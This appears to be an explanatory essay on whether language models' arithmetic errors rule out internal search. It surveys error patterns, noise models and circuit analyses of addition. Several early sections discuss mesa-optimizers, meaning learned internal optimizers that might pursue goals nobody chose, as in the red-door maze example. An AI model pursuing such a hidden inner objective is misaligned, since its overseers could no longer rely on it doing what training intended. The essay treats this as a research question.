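# What arithmetic errors show, and do not show, about internal search in language models

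## The inference and the terms needed to judge it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text. They can get long sums wrong, and their wrong answers tend to follow recognisable patterns. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model might answer 5679006, which is the total when the first number is shifted one place to the left. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of numbers to illustrate a misalignment error, a sum computed as if one number had shifted by one or more places. The paper's other main category is the close carry error, in which the model carries a one from a column that adds up to only 9, as when 10 + 19 becomes 39, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Together, the two kinds make up more than half of the mistakes of every model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

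Some readers infer from mistakes like these that the network has no general machinery for searching among options. They reason that a system that could really work problems out would not make such mistakes, so the network must rely on a large collection of small rules. The conclusion matters well beyond arithmetic because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns networks that do contain such machinery and use it to pursue goals that nobody chose. If a wrong sum could rule that out, it would be an easy and very welcome test.

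### From input to answer

A language model receives a number as tokens, which are chunks of text, rather than as a quantity. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts all text into these chunks. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 arrives as 123 and 45. Google's Gemma 3 gets one token per digit. Llama3-8B, a Meta model whose internals researchers often study, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000.

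The network turns the tokens into lists of numbers and sends them up through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layers below it. At the top, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. One such run is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed and information only moves upward within a pass, so a pass has a hard limit on how many steps it can perform in sequence, as *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out. For a longer answer, the network runs again with the new token added to the end of its input. It therefore writes a total from the left, while the schoolbook method works from the right, where the carries begin.

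A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. Each written step becomes input for later passes, so a computation too long for one pass can be spread over many. A model that writes out options and rejects some of them is searching in text that people can read. The dispute is about search inside the network, which nobody can see by reading the output.

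Researchers try to isolate a circuit, the subset of a network's components that carries out a given task. Most of their tests change a component's activity and check whether the answer changes. Ablation removes the activity, while patching replaces it with the same component's activity on another input. For example, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, could run a model on "226 − 68 =" and give one component its activity from "21 + 17 =". A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from the network's activity without changing that activity. It can succeed even when the network does not use that quantity.

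### Algorithms, heuristics and search

Long addition is an algorithm. Lining up the digits, adding each column from the right, and carrying when a column exceeds 9 gives the right answer for any two numbers, whatever their length. A heuristic is a rule that helps on some inputs but doesn't guarantee a right answer. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in Llama3-8B that becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the tokens in that range more likely. This helps with 226 − 68 = 158, but it leaves about thirty candidates. If many independent rules like this one each make some tokens slightly more likely, the right token can still end up the most likely. Such a collection of rules, with no single procedure that produces the answer, is called a bag of heuristics.

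A computation searches when it generates or compares candidates and selects one by some criterion, as a chess program does with moves. NicholasKees and janus warn against defining search too narrowly, because people often search over constraints instead of complete solutions. A chess player, for example, looks for the threats that any good plan has to meet, which rules out most possible plans without listing them. There is also no agreement on whether natural selection or the training of a neural network counts as search.

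One attempt at a common measure is to count bits. A process that narrows 2^N candidates down to one does N bits of optimization, so picking the right total from about a thousand possible ones is about ten bits (2^10 = 1,024). A lookup table, long addition, and a program that guesses totals and checks them by subtraction all do the same ten bits. The count measures how far a computation narrows the candidates, but the dispute is about the method it uses.

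Search is general-purpose when one mechanism can serve many kinds of task and goal. NicholasKees and janus argue that this requires the target to be an input to the search rather than built into it. A route planner has this property on a small scale, since it accepts any start and any destination. A network with general-purpose internal search would contain a mechanism that could take a chess position or a travel plan, along with whatever criterion applied, and look for something that scores well by that criterion.

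Finding heuristics in a network does not show that the network isn't searching, because search programs often use heuristics themselves. A*, a standard method for finding routes, uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. An algorithm also need not involve search. A pocket calculator, for example, adds with an exact algorithm and does no searching. Evidence that a network uses heuristics instead of an algorithm therefore doesn't establish that it uses heuristics instead of search.

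### What makes a system an optimizer

The standard definition of an optimizer comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system". Training fits this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights for those that do well on the training objective. If the trained network also runs a search of this kind, it is a second optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". A plainer name is "internal optimizer".

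*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introductory text, gives the usual explanation for why training would produce internal search: when a model has to handle a wide variety of inputs, planning to find a good answer can work better than memorizing one for every situation. The text adds that this can also happen in next-word prediction. The danger is that the inner objective only has to agree with the training objective on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its performance in training doesn't show which.

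"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure, so good results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the searching. The same reasoning works against the argument from arithmetic, because a wrong sum is also behaviour, and behaviour can be only indirect evidence about internal structure.

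*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a forum post, objects that the structural definition excludes humans, who do most of their optimizing implicitly and are supposed to be the prime example of a mesa-optimizer. One commenter on the post proposed using the intentional stance instead, which credits a system with goals when that is a good way to interpret it, whether or not it searches internally. Hubinger defended the original definition on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, arguing that it is hard to say how likely a training process is to produce an optimizer without knowing what an optimizer looks like. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* treats explicit search as the standard meaning but also considers wider ones, and distinguishes "mesa-search" from "mesa-control". A thermostat is a familiar example of control without search, since it steers a temperature without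 comparing candidates.

Behavioural definitions also have problems. NicholasKees and janus quote Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system as one that reliably moves toward a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. When they try to apply this to internal computation, the definition seems to include an image classifier, because it assigns one label to each of a huge range of pictures. Hardly anyone who worries about internal optimizers has image classifiers in mind.

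The argument based on wrong sums would also fail under a behavioural definition. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that wandering at random looks the same as pursuing a goal when the goal is out of reach. For example, a mouse in a grid with no cheese may be hunting for cheese or just walking about. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that consistent failure may reflect limited capability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour, so it pairs behavioural tests with probes.

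The structural definition is appropriate here because the conclusion under examination is about search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this definition in a footnote. They ultimately fear optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. Even a proof that a model contains no search would therefore leave some of the safety concern unresolved.

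### Four claims that run together

"It adds by rules of thumb, so nothing in there is searching" packs together at least four claims:

- No general algorithm for addition: the network has no single procedure that would correctly add any two numbers within its reach.
- No search on addition: whatever the network does with a sum, it does not compare candidate totals and select one.
- No search on any task: the network does not search on sums, chess, rhymes or anything else.
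- No general-purpose internal search: the network has no one search mechanism that it can apply to many kinds of task and goal.

A system can have a general algorithm for addition, search on a particular task, or general-purpose search without having all three. A calculator has a general algorithm for addition and does no search when it adds. A network that looked ahead in chess but did nothing similar elsewhere would be a counterexample to "no search on any task", even though it lacked general-purpose search. A network might also have general-purpose search and never use it on sums. People are at least a loose precedent for the last case, since someone who gets a long sum wrong in their head can still plan a holiday.

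If a network searches on no task, it has no working general-purpose search. But the two claims about addition do not imply that a network searches on no task, or that it has no working general-purpose search, without a further assumption about when a network with search would use it.

### The inference, step by step

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The model's errors in arithmetic are systematic.
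2. Systematic errors show that the model computes sums by heuristics.
3. A model with general-purpose internal search would apply it to arithmetic.
4. So the model has no general-purpose internal search.

The conclusion still requires the assumption that a model computing sums by heuristics is not also searching. That is not guaranteed, since heuristics can be part of a search, as they are in A*. With that assumption added, the argument is valid: if the model had search, it would show up in arithmetic; it does not show up, so the model lacks it. The remaining question is whether the premises are true.

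Tallies of wrong answers bear on premise 1 and support it fairly well. The errors that Bie and colleagues sorted are far from randomly scattered digits, though the word "systematic" needs qualifying. Close carry errors occur at predictable places, but in the data, whether a model errs at any given one of those places looks much like the toss of a biased coin.

Premise 2 infers the mechanism from the pattern of errors, but the pattern alone does not support that inference. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found stereotyped errors concentrated on the fourth digit of certain answers. They took this as "highly suggestive of some underlying algorithm", noting that cognitive scientists often treat stereotyped errors as a sign of systematic processing. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of premise 2, though it rests on the same kind of evidence. A faulty algorithm and a bag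 of heuristics both make patterned mistakes. Telling them apart requires examining the circuit and using probes to check whether the correct total was present inside the network when it output a wrong one.

Error counts don't bear on premise 3, which is a claim about what training favours and what a forward pass has enough compute and memory to do. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses compute and memory that a network could use to run a better policy directly. If that holds for sums in particular, a network could add by rules that need little compute and still search on other tasks. The argument relies on premise 3 to extend its conclusion from addition to other tasks, but people who find the argument persuasive rarely defend that premise.

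Studies of other tasks can test the conclusion directly rather than the premises. A solid demonstration of general-purpose search in a model that also makes arithmetic errors would refute the argument, however well supported premises 1 and 2 were.

### Who argues this way

Few people seem to state the whole chain of inference openly. It is mostly implicit in remarks that a network would add more reliably if it worked through questions as a person does. *Against LLM Reductionism* (Grunewald, 2023) describes the general habit of calling language models "just" pattern matchers or "just" lookup tables, which implies further claims that are false or at least not obviously true. The claim that no search happens anywhere inside the model seems to be one of them.

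Writers who openly doubt internal search tend to base their arguments on something other than arithmetic. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training under a fixed compute budget may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". It limits its conclusion to search and leaves open other forms of inner optimization. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that, for technical reasons, explicit internal optimization makes sense in brains but not in neural networks. One commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* guessed that general-purpose search needs deep serial computation, which is awkward for a system that has to compress its progress into one token at a time. Another replied that human thoughts also come from "pretty janky mechanisms" and work together impressively.

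Arguments from failure do exist, but they use other tasks or reach other conclusions. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* uses poor performance at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, to judge what such systems will ever contribute to science. It concerns reasoning ability, not internal optimizers. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) is closer. It tested several leading models of the time on 100 problems in four categories. They scored well on basic arithmetic, advanced operations and testing for primes, but consistently failed at the Game of 24, in which the player must combine given numbers to make 24. The study attributes this failure to the puzzle's demand for search. That explanation may or may not be right, but it is at least based on a task that requires search.

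The papers most likely to be cited for the inference do not make it. Bie and colleagues conclude that current models are "not finding reliable implementations for addition", which is only the claim about a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examine the mechanism more closely. They based their case for a bag of heuristics mainly on prompts that the models had answered correctly, so it does not depend on interpreting errors. They write that the finding "could apply to additional reasoning tasks" but make no claim about optimizers. They also caution that models which receive numbers one digit at a time might work differently, because the robust methods people use depend on separating a number into its digits.

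## Reading the errors: what kinds occur and what faults could cause them

Whether patterned errors point to heuristics depends on what the patterns are and on which faults could produce them. Much of the evidence on well-known models comes from Bie and colleagues, a team at Google. They gave each model 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and did much better than the rest.

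Their marking was lenient. They removed commas, picked out the run of digits closest to the right total, and accepted the reply if that run matched the total exactly. "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would pass if the total was 1234, although an answer written with a space, as in "1 234", would fail. Even so, every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, however.

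All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how well current flagship models add. The paper also doesn't give the reasoning settings. Several of the models can write out long working before they reply, and prompting them for just the answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. This matters for the argument about search because an error partway through written working is weak evidence about what a model can do in one forward pass. Later studies of arithmetic have used newer but small models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, and *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) used models such as Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion.

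### Numbers lined up wrongly

To find misalignment errors, Bie and colleagues calculated what each total would be if one of the numbers moved by up to ten places in either direction. If the first six digits of a model's wrong answer matched one of these shifted totals, they counted it as a misalignment. They didn't require a longer match because a model's mistakes tend to compound as it writes. Chance matches are still rare, because with 20 shifted totals and about a million possible six-digit openings, a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. They excluded answers that just repeated one of the two numbers.

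| Model | Misalignment and close carry errors, as a share of all its errors | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | no consistent direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

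Most of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were misalignments, while most of Claude Opus 4.1's were close carries. Leaving GPT-5 aside, the usual shift is the width of one full token. A model that reads one digit per token tends to be out by one place, and a model that reads three digits per token tends to be out by three. (For Claude and Gemini 2.5, Bie and colleagues inferred the width from how the token count grows with the length of a number.)

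GPT-5 is also significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers is a multiple of three, which fits this picture. Grouping a seven-digit number in threes leaves one digit over, which changes the place value of every group before it. In 123456, the group 456 stands for 456, but in 1234567, which is split into 123, 456 and 7, it stands for 4,560. A network that misjudges the number of digits in the last group by one will put the earlier groups in the wrong columns.

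The same periodic pattern appears in how often the models misalign. Bie and colleagues ran a frequency analysis of the misalignment rate against length and found a peak at one cycle every three lengths for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but no such peak for the models that read single digits. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though, because the single-digit models tended to misalign more often overall. It explains where some errors occur better than why models misalign at all.

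In the example from the start, 555555 + 123456, the wrong answer is the correct sum for a misaligned problem. With the first number one place too far to the left, the problem becomes 5555550 + 123456. From the right, 0 + 6 is 6. Then 5 + 5 is 10, which gives 0 and carries 1, and 5 + 4 + 1 is 10, which again gives 0 and carries 1. Then 5 + 3 + 1 is 9, and the remaining columns give 7, 6 and 5. The total is 5679006.

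Column addition produces this answer when someone misaligns the numbers. A system with no procedure for adding would have no particular reason to arrive at it. So a misalignment error is, if anything, weak evidence that a procedure is present, and it isn't evidence that one is absent. The evidence is weak because the detection rule needs only six matching digits, and because a collection of separate rules, each reading the digits at a given place, could make the same error by reading the wrong place.

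### Carries that go wrong one at a time

To count close carry errors, Bie and colleagues found the leftmost wrong digit in each wrong answer. They counted a close carry error if that digit was one too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or one too low and that column added up to 10. The column total includes any carry from further right, so in 199 + 199 the middle column adds up to 19 and is not a close case.

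To check whether this rule was catching something real, they recorded how far off the first wrong digit was in every wrong answer and what the next column added up to. The two combinations that define a close carry error were much more common than any others. Close carry errors are also local. On numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' mistakes fell into two groups, one only a few digits away from the right answer, with many close carry errors, and one far away, with many misalignments.

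It makes sense that errors cluster where a column totals 9 or 10. A very rough estimate of the total is enough to tell that 4 won't carry and 17 will, but it can't reliably separate 9, which doesn't carry, from 10, which does. According to Bolton and colleagues, another 2026 study, by Wen and colleagues, treats the carry as a noisy quantity that the network rounds down, so noise near a boundary produces a digit that is off by one.

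If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 75-digit sum has about fifteen. A model that handles 49 out of 50 close carries correctly (p = 0.02) will therefore get about 92% of 20-digit sums right (0.98^4), but only about 74% of 75-digit sums (0.98^15).

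Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They chose p for each model to match its overall error rate on those sums, excluding sums that went wrong in some other way. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, that count should follow a geometric distribution, with probability p(1 − p)^i of exactly i successes before the first failure. The match was often close, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally better accuracy on the lowest digits.

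Someone who believed that a column that adds up to 9 should carry would get every such column wrong. In the worked example the model gets nearly all of them right, so a wrong rule doesn't explain the errors. Something in the model distinguishes 9 from 10 and occasionally fails. It could be a column procedure with one unreliable step, or a set of competing rules in which the wrong digit sometimes gets slightly more support than the right one.

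Many errors fit neither description, including 37% of GPT-5's. Some models also gave runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct total and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. Dalton saw something similar in the small Olmo model, which often failed to finish a six-digit sum because its output degenerated and stopped making progress. It would be hard to tell from such a failure whether the model was following a procedure.

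### What children's mistakes suggest

In the 1970s, researchers on computer tutoring had the same kind of problem with schoolchildren. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) wanted to work out a pupil's method from his wrong answers alone. One pupil wrote 328 + 917 = 1345 instead of 1245. He correctly carried 1 from the ones to the tens, but he never cleared the carry, so he added it to the hundreds as well and got 13 instead of 12. A child who counts carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them back would make this error.

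For much of a school year, another boy's teacher thought his arithmetic was random. A word problem asked him to add 2,975 miles and 1,828 miles, and he answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. Whenever a column added up to more than 9, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units, so he wrote 1 for both 5 + 8 and 9 + 8. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication.

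Brown and colleagues concluded that pupils are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure. They described each fault, or bug, as a small change to a correct method. Such a diagnosis is easy to test because it gives the exact wrong answer the pupil should write for the next problem. In *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, VanLehn credits Brown and Burton's studies with finding a "surprisingly large variety" of bugs in skills such as subtraction. Brown and VanLehn describe diagnostic programs that examined the work of thousands of students and produced a large catalogue of precisely defined subtraction bugs.

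The children's systematic errors came from procedures, but this precedent is only limited evidence about language models. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) noted that programs of this kind had been unable to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. We also know beforehand that the children were taught column addition, and because it is disputed whether a network has learned it, the same pattern of errors should be less persuasive in a network.

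Misalignment looks much like a child's bug, since it is the standard method with one step changed. The close carry errors look more like slips. We could use them to predict roughly how many of a model's next fifteen close carries will fail and what the wrong digit will be, but not which ones will fail.

### Close in digits, far in value

Some wrong answers help narrow down how a network represents numbers. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833. A model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The answers 633 and 823 are off by 200 and 10, but each has only one wrong digit.

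When Llama 3 8B was given 5,000 problems with seven numbers to add and a total below 1,000, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last one. The model was also asked which of two numbers was larger when only one digit differed. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it had been comparing magnitudes, it should have done much better on 121 and 921 than on 121 and 122.

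An adder that represented each number as a size on a scale, with some noise, would usually miss by a little, so these errors are strong evidence that Llama 3 8B doesn't add that way. The model's accuracy also counts against memorization, because it gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are around 10^14 such sums, far more than any training data could contain.

Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the network by training probes that place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and read off the position of each one. On numbers the probes had not seen in training, they recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was about 70% in base 5 and less than 20% in most other bases. A probe for the number as a whole was right less than 1% of the time. The digit result is a little surprising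 for Llama, which receives 833 as one token and so has to learn from its training that the number contains an 8 and two 3s.

To test whether the network uses these digits, Levy and Geva turned one digit's position halfway round the circle while the model was working on a problem such as 375 + 0. This should change 375 to 325. They got exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and something close to it in about half. A straight-line version of the same edit, aimed at a specific number, worked less than 1% of the time. So the network makes some use of the circular digits, but the success rate is low enough that it probably also represents the number in other ways, as they acknowledge.

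A network may keep digits separate because this protects numbers from noise. If it stored 120 as a magnitude, noise of 1% could turn it into 121, but the same noise would be too small to change any digit if it stored a 1, a 2 and a 0. Separate digits are compatible with both a column procedure and a bag of heuristics with rules for each digit. An answer of 823 instead of 833 could therefore come from a mistake in the tens column or from rules whose combined output was wrong for that digit.

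Multiplication errors follow another pattern. Bolton and colleagues tested five small models on 16,991 products. The account that treats addition errors as noise near a carry boundary fitted their results for products of two two-digit numbers worse than a flat line did. In Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, they found that 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A carry that is out by one always changes a digit's parity, so such slips can't explain most of these errors, though they do seem to cause most errors in the highest columns.

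A bag of heuristics accounts for this naturally, since a rule for odd and even could succeed where the rules for the exact digit fail. But a crude search that tried digits and checked only whether they were odd or even would produce the same pattern. The pattern also doesn't appear in all language models. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, both of which got most of the products wrong.

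### Noise that builds up with length

The explanations so far attribute errors to a fault in some step. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that long tasks can fail even when every step is nearly right. Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the network's current computation. Each step of a long addition needs only two digits and a carry, so the rest of the input should contribute nothing. In a real network the settings are slightly off, so each irrelevant token contributes a little.

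Longer inputs have more irrelevant tokens. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the stray contributions from these tokens mostly push in the same direction, because the tokens come from a small set (the ten digits) and the network processes them all with the same slightly wrong settings. The typical error then grows in proportion to the length. The network outputs the token closest to the result of its computation. This works like rounding, so the digit is wrong only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

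To get a formula, they assume that the error can point in q independent directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that might plausibly beat the right one, and that its size in each direction follows a bell curve. The accuracy on a task of length c is then

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The ratio is simply the probability that the error stays below the threshold. The other parameter, r, is a noise rate, and rc² is the average squared error divided by the square of the threshold.

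The formula is simpler when q = 2. Γ(1) is 1 and γ(1, y) is 1 − exp(−y), so the accuracy is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r = 0.0001, then for c = 50, rc² is 0.25 and the accuracy is 1 − exp(−4), or 98%. For c = 100, rc² is 1 and the accuracy is 63%. For c = 200, rc² is 4 and the accuracy is 22%.

A model with these values would look competent at 50 digits and incapable at 200, even though it used the same method for both. Accuracy falls more gradually if the chance of error per digit is constant. If accuracy is again 63% at 100 digits, it would be 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli considered a formula of this kind, with independent errors at each output token, and report that it doesn't fit their data well. They expect errors within a task to be correlated, because a network that has processed an early token slightly wrongly keeps using the result until the end.

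They tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning switched on. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of multiplications and additions to a starting number
- choosing the items in a list with the largest total when no two may be neighbours
- the Tower of Hanoi
- plain addition
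- addition by a prescribed method
- addition in binary
- multiplying 7869 by numbers of increasing length

With two adjustable parameters for each model and task, the curve followed the measured accuracy well almost everywhere.

Several prompts supplied the method. For the problem of choosing items, the prompt contained detailed pseudocode. For the Tower of Hanoi, it gave a rule that determines which disc to move at each step from the binary form of the step number, so the model only had to apply it. Accuracy still collapsed as the tasks got longer, much as it had in earlier work that attributed the collapse to a breakdown of reasoning. Lack of an algorithm is unlikely to explain the collapse on these tasks, since the prompts provided one.

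Spelling out the steps of addition did help, though. For the values of q involved, the formula gives an accuracy of about 60 to 65% at the length where rc² reaches 1. Going by the fitted parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 both reach that point at about 16 digits in plain addition. With the steps spelled out, Flash reaches it at about 24 digits and DeepSeek at about 32. Noise may explain the shape of the decline, but how soon accuracy declines depends partly on which procedure the model follows.

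The formula failed completely in one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. Raju and Netrapalli think the model may use different algorithms for different lengths, which would make its errors erratic. They tested this by prompting the model to split each number into digits, reverse the two lists, pair the digits, add each pair and handle the carries. They left the word "addition" out of the prompt to avoid triggering methods the model had already learned. With this prompt, the model's accuracy followed the formula's curve.

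This is reasonable evidence for their explanation, but there may be another. Bie and colleagues found that most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were misalignments, and telling a model to pair off reversed lists of digits amounts to telling it to line the numbers up. The curve may have become regular because the prompt reduced this one erratic kind of error, not because the model switched from many algorithms to one.

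The good fits elsewhere are also weaker evidence for the mechanism than they look. The formula fits about equally well, on average, if the typical error grows with the square root of the length rather than the length itself. Raju and Netrapalli prefer length itself because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret as a count of competing tokens. Yet the fitted q for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the prescribed method of addition is 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a count. Fitting a smooth decline with two free parameters is not very demanding, and other accounts could probably do it too.

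They also tested whether labelling each digit with its place helps, as it should if stray attention is the problem. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials, in which the digit for 10^k is labelled x^k. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also included an instruction to check the conversions carefully, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

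### Two conclusions from similar failures

Bie and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can in principle add exactly. They attribute the failures to "error-prone strategies" and call for new designs, data and training. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that failures on long repetitive tasks needn't mean that reasoning has collapsed, since small errors in attention would produce them anyway.

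The two papers may disagree less than they seem to about whether errors are independent. Bie and colleagues tested independence only on sums with 15 close carries and estimated p from those same sums, so their result leaves open whether p rises as numbers get longer, as it would if noise accumulated. The conditions also differed. Raju and Netrapalli turned on written reasoning and asked for intermediate steps in some tasks, while Bie and colleagues asked only for the answer. A model may well follow a procedure when it writes out the steps but use a looser method when it doesn't.

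Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an algorithm. A clerk who knows long addition and slips on one in every fifty hard carries is unreliable, but it would be odd to say that the clerk adds by rules of thumb. If the models are like this clerk, Bie and colleagues are right that the models add unreliably, but premise 2 is wrong, because the systematic errors come from a general procedure carried out with noise.

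The errors alone don't settle whether the models are like the clerk. Raju and Netrapalli grant that models seem to use inconsistent algorithms for tasks like arithmetic, and their best example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain addition. For Llama 3 8B at least, the tallies rule out an adder that works on magnitudes and misses by a little. They also make a fixed wrong rule for carrying unlikely in the models whose close carry errors look like coin tosses. A noisy column procedure and a large set of digit rules both remain possible, and they would work quite differently inside the model. The procedure would need to pass a carry from one column to the next, whereas each digit rule could act directly on the input, with the rules' contributions added together.

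## How models compute sums internally

Nikankin and colleagues make the most detailed case that models do arithmetic with a large set of rules. They traced short arithmetic prompts through four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and no worked examples. Each prompt had four tokens, such as 226, −, 68 and =, and the answer was a single token, so the model had to compute it in one forward pass.

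### A subtraction traced through Llama3-8B

Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately and contains the neurons. To find out which components matter for 226 − 68, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of one MLP or attention unit at a time with its activity on another prompt, such as 21 + 17. They then measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose.

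Only a few attention heads mattered. Each copies a number or the operator to the last position, where the network has to produce the answer. The MLPs in the middle and later layers do most of the remaining computation. Consistent with this, probes could decode the correct answer with high accuracy only at the last position and only from about layer 16 of 32 onward.

To check how much of the computation they had found, Nikankin and colleagues left the components of this circuit unchanged and replaced everything else with its average activity over many arithmetic prompts. They scored the result by how strongly the network still favoured the correct token, from 0 (every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact network). The circuit scored 0.96 on average across the four operations. Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep the score high. Roughly 45% of the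 neurons important for each operation were important only for that one.

They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and checked which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to a property of one number, and these often pass information to later layers instead of favouring particular answers. A program compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit a given heuristic, such as "the first number is even". If the overlap was above 60%, the program counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. It classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

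Nikankin and colleagues also switched neurons off to test whether those that match a pattern contribute to the answer. Removing all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The drop was only partial because several heuristics support each answer, and because some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their heuristic. Removing neurons from many of the heuristics that fit a prompt reduced accuracy far more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought it close to zero.

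Nikankin and colleagues also searched published checkpoints from Pythia's training for an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, but didn't find one. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest checkpoint where it was good at arithmetic, and the final set developed gradually from there.

### Wrong answers from the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model that relies on a bag of heuristics makes errors because too few heuristics apply to the prompt. They compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but the total support for the right answer was slightly weaker.

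This difference is slight, and the sample is small. The analysis also didn't add up the support for wrong tokens, and the right token needs more support than any of them. The result still counts against the idea that each error exposes a missing rule. The same neurons seem to produce both right and wrong answers, and sometimes the right answer doesn't get quite enough support.

This weakens premise 2, the claim that systematic errors show that a model computes sums by heuristics. A bag of heuristics that always scored the right token far above the others would make no errors. The number of errors therefore measures how reliable a mechanism is, not what kind of mechanism it is.

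The findings may not extend to newer models, since GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 from 2024. All of the numbers fitted into single tokens, so the circuit never had to line up digits from different tokens or carry from one token to the next, which is where many of the errors in long sums arise. Nikankin and colleagues also searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so they could have missed a component that matters only when the model answers incorrectly.

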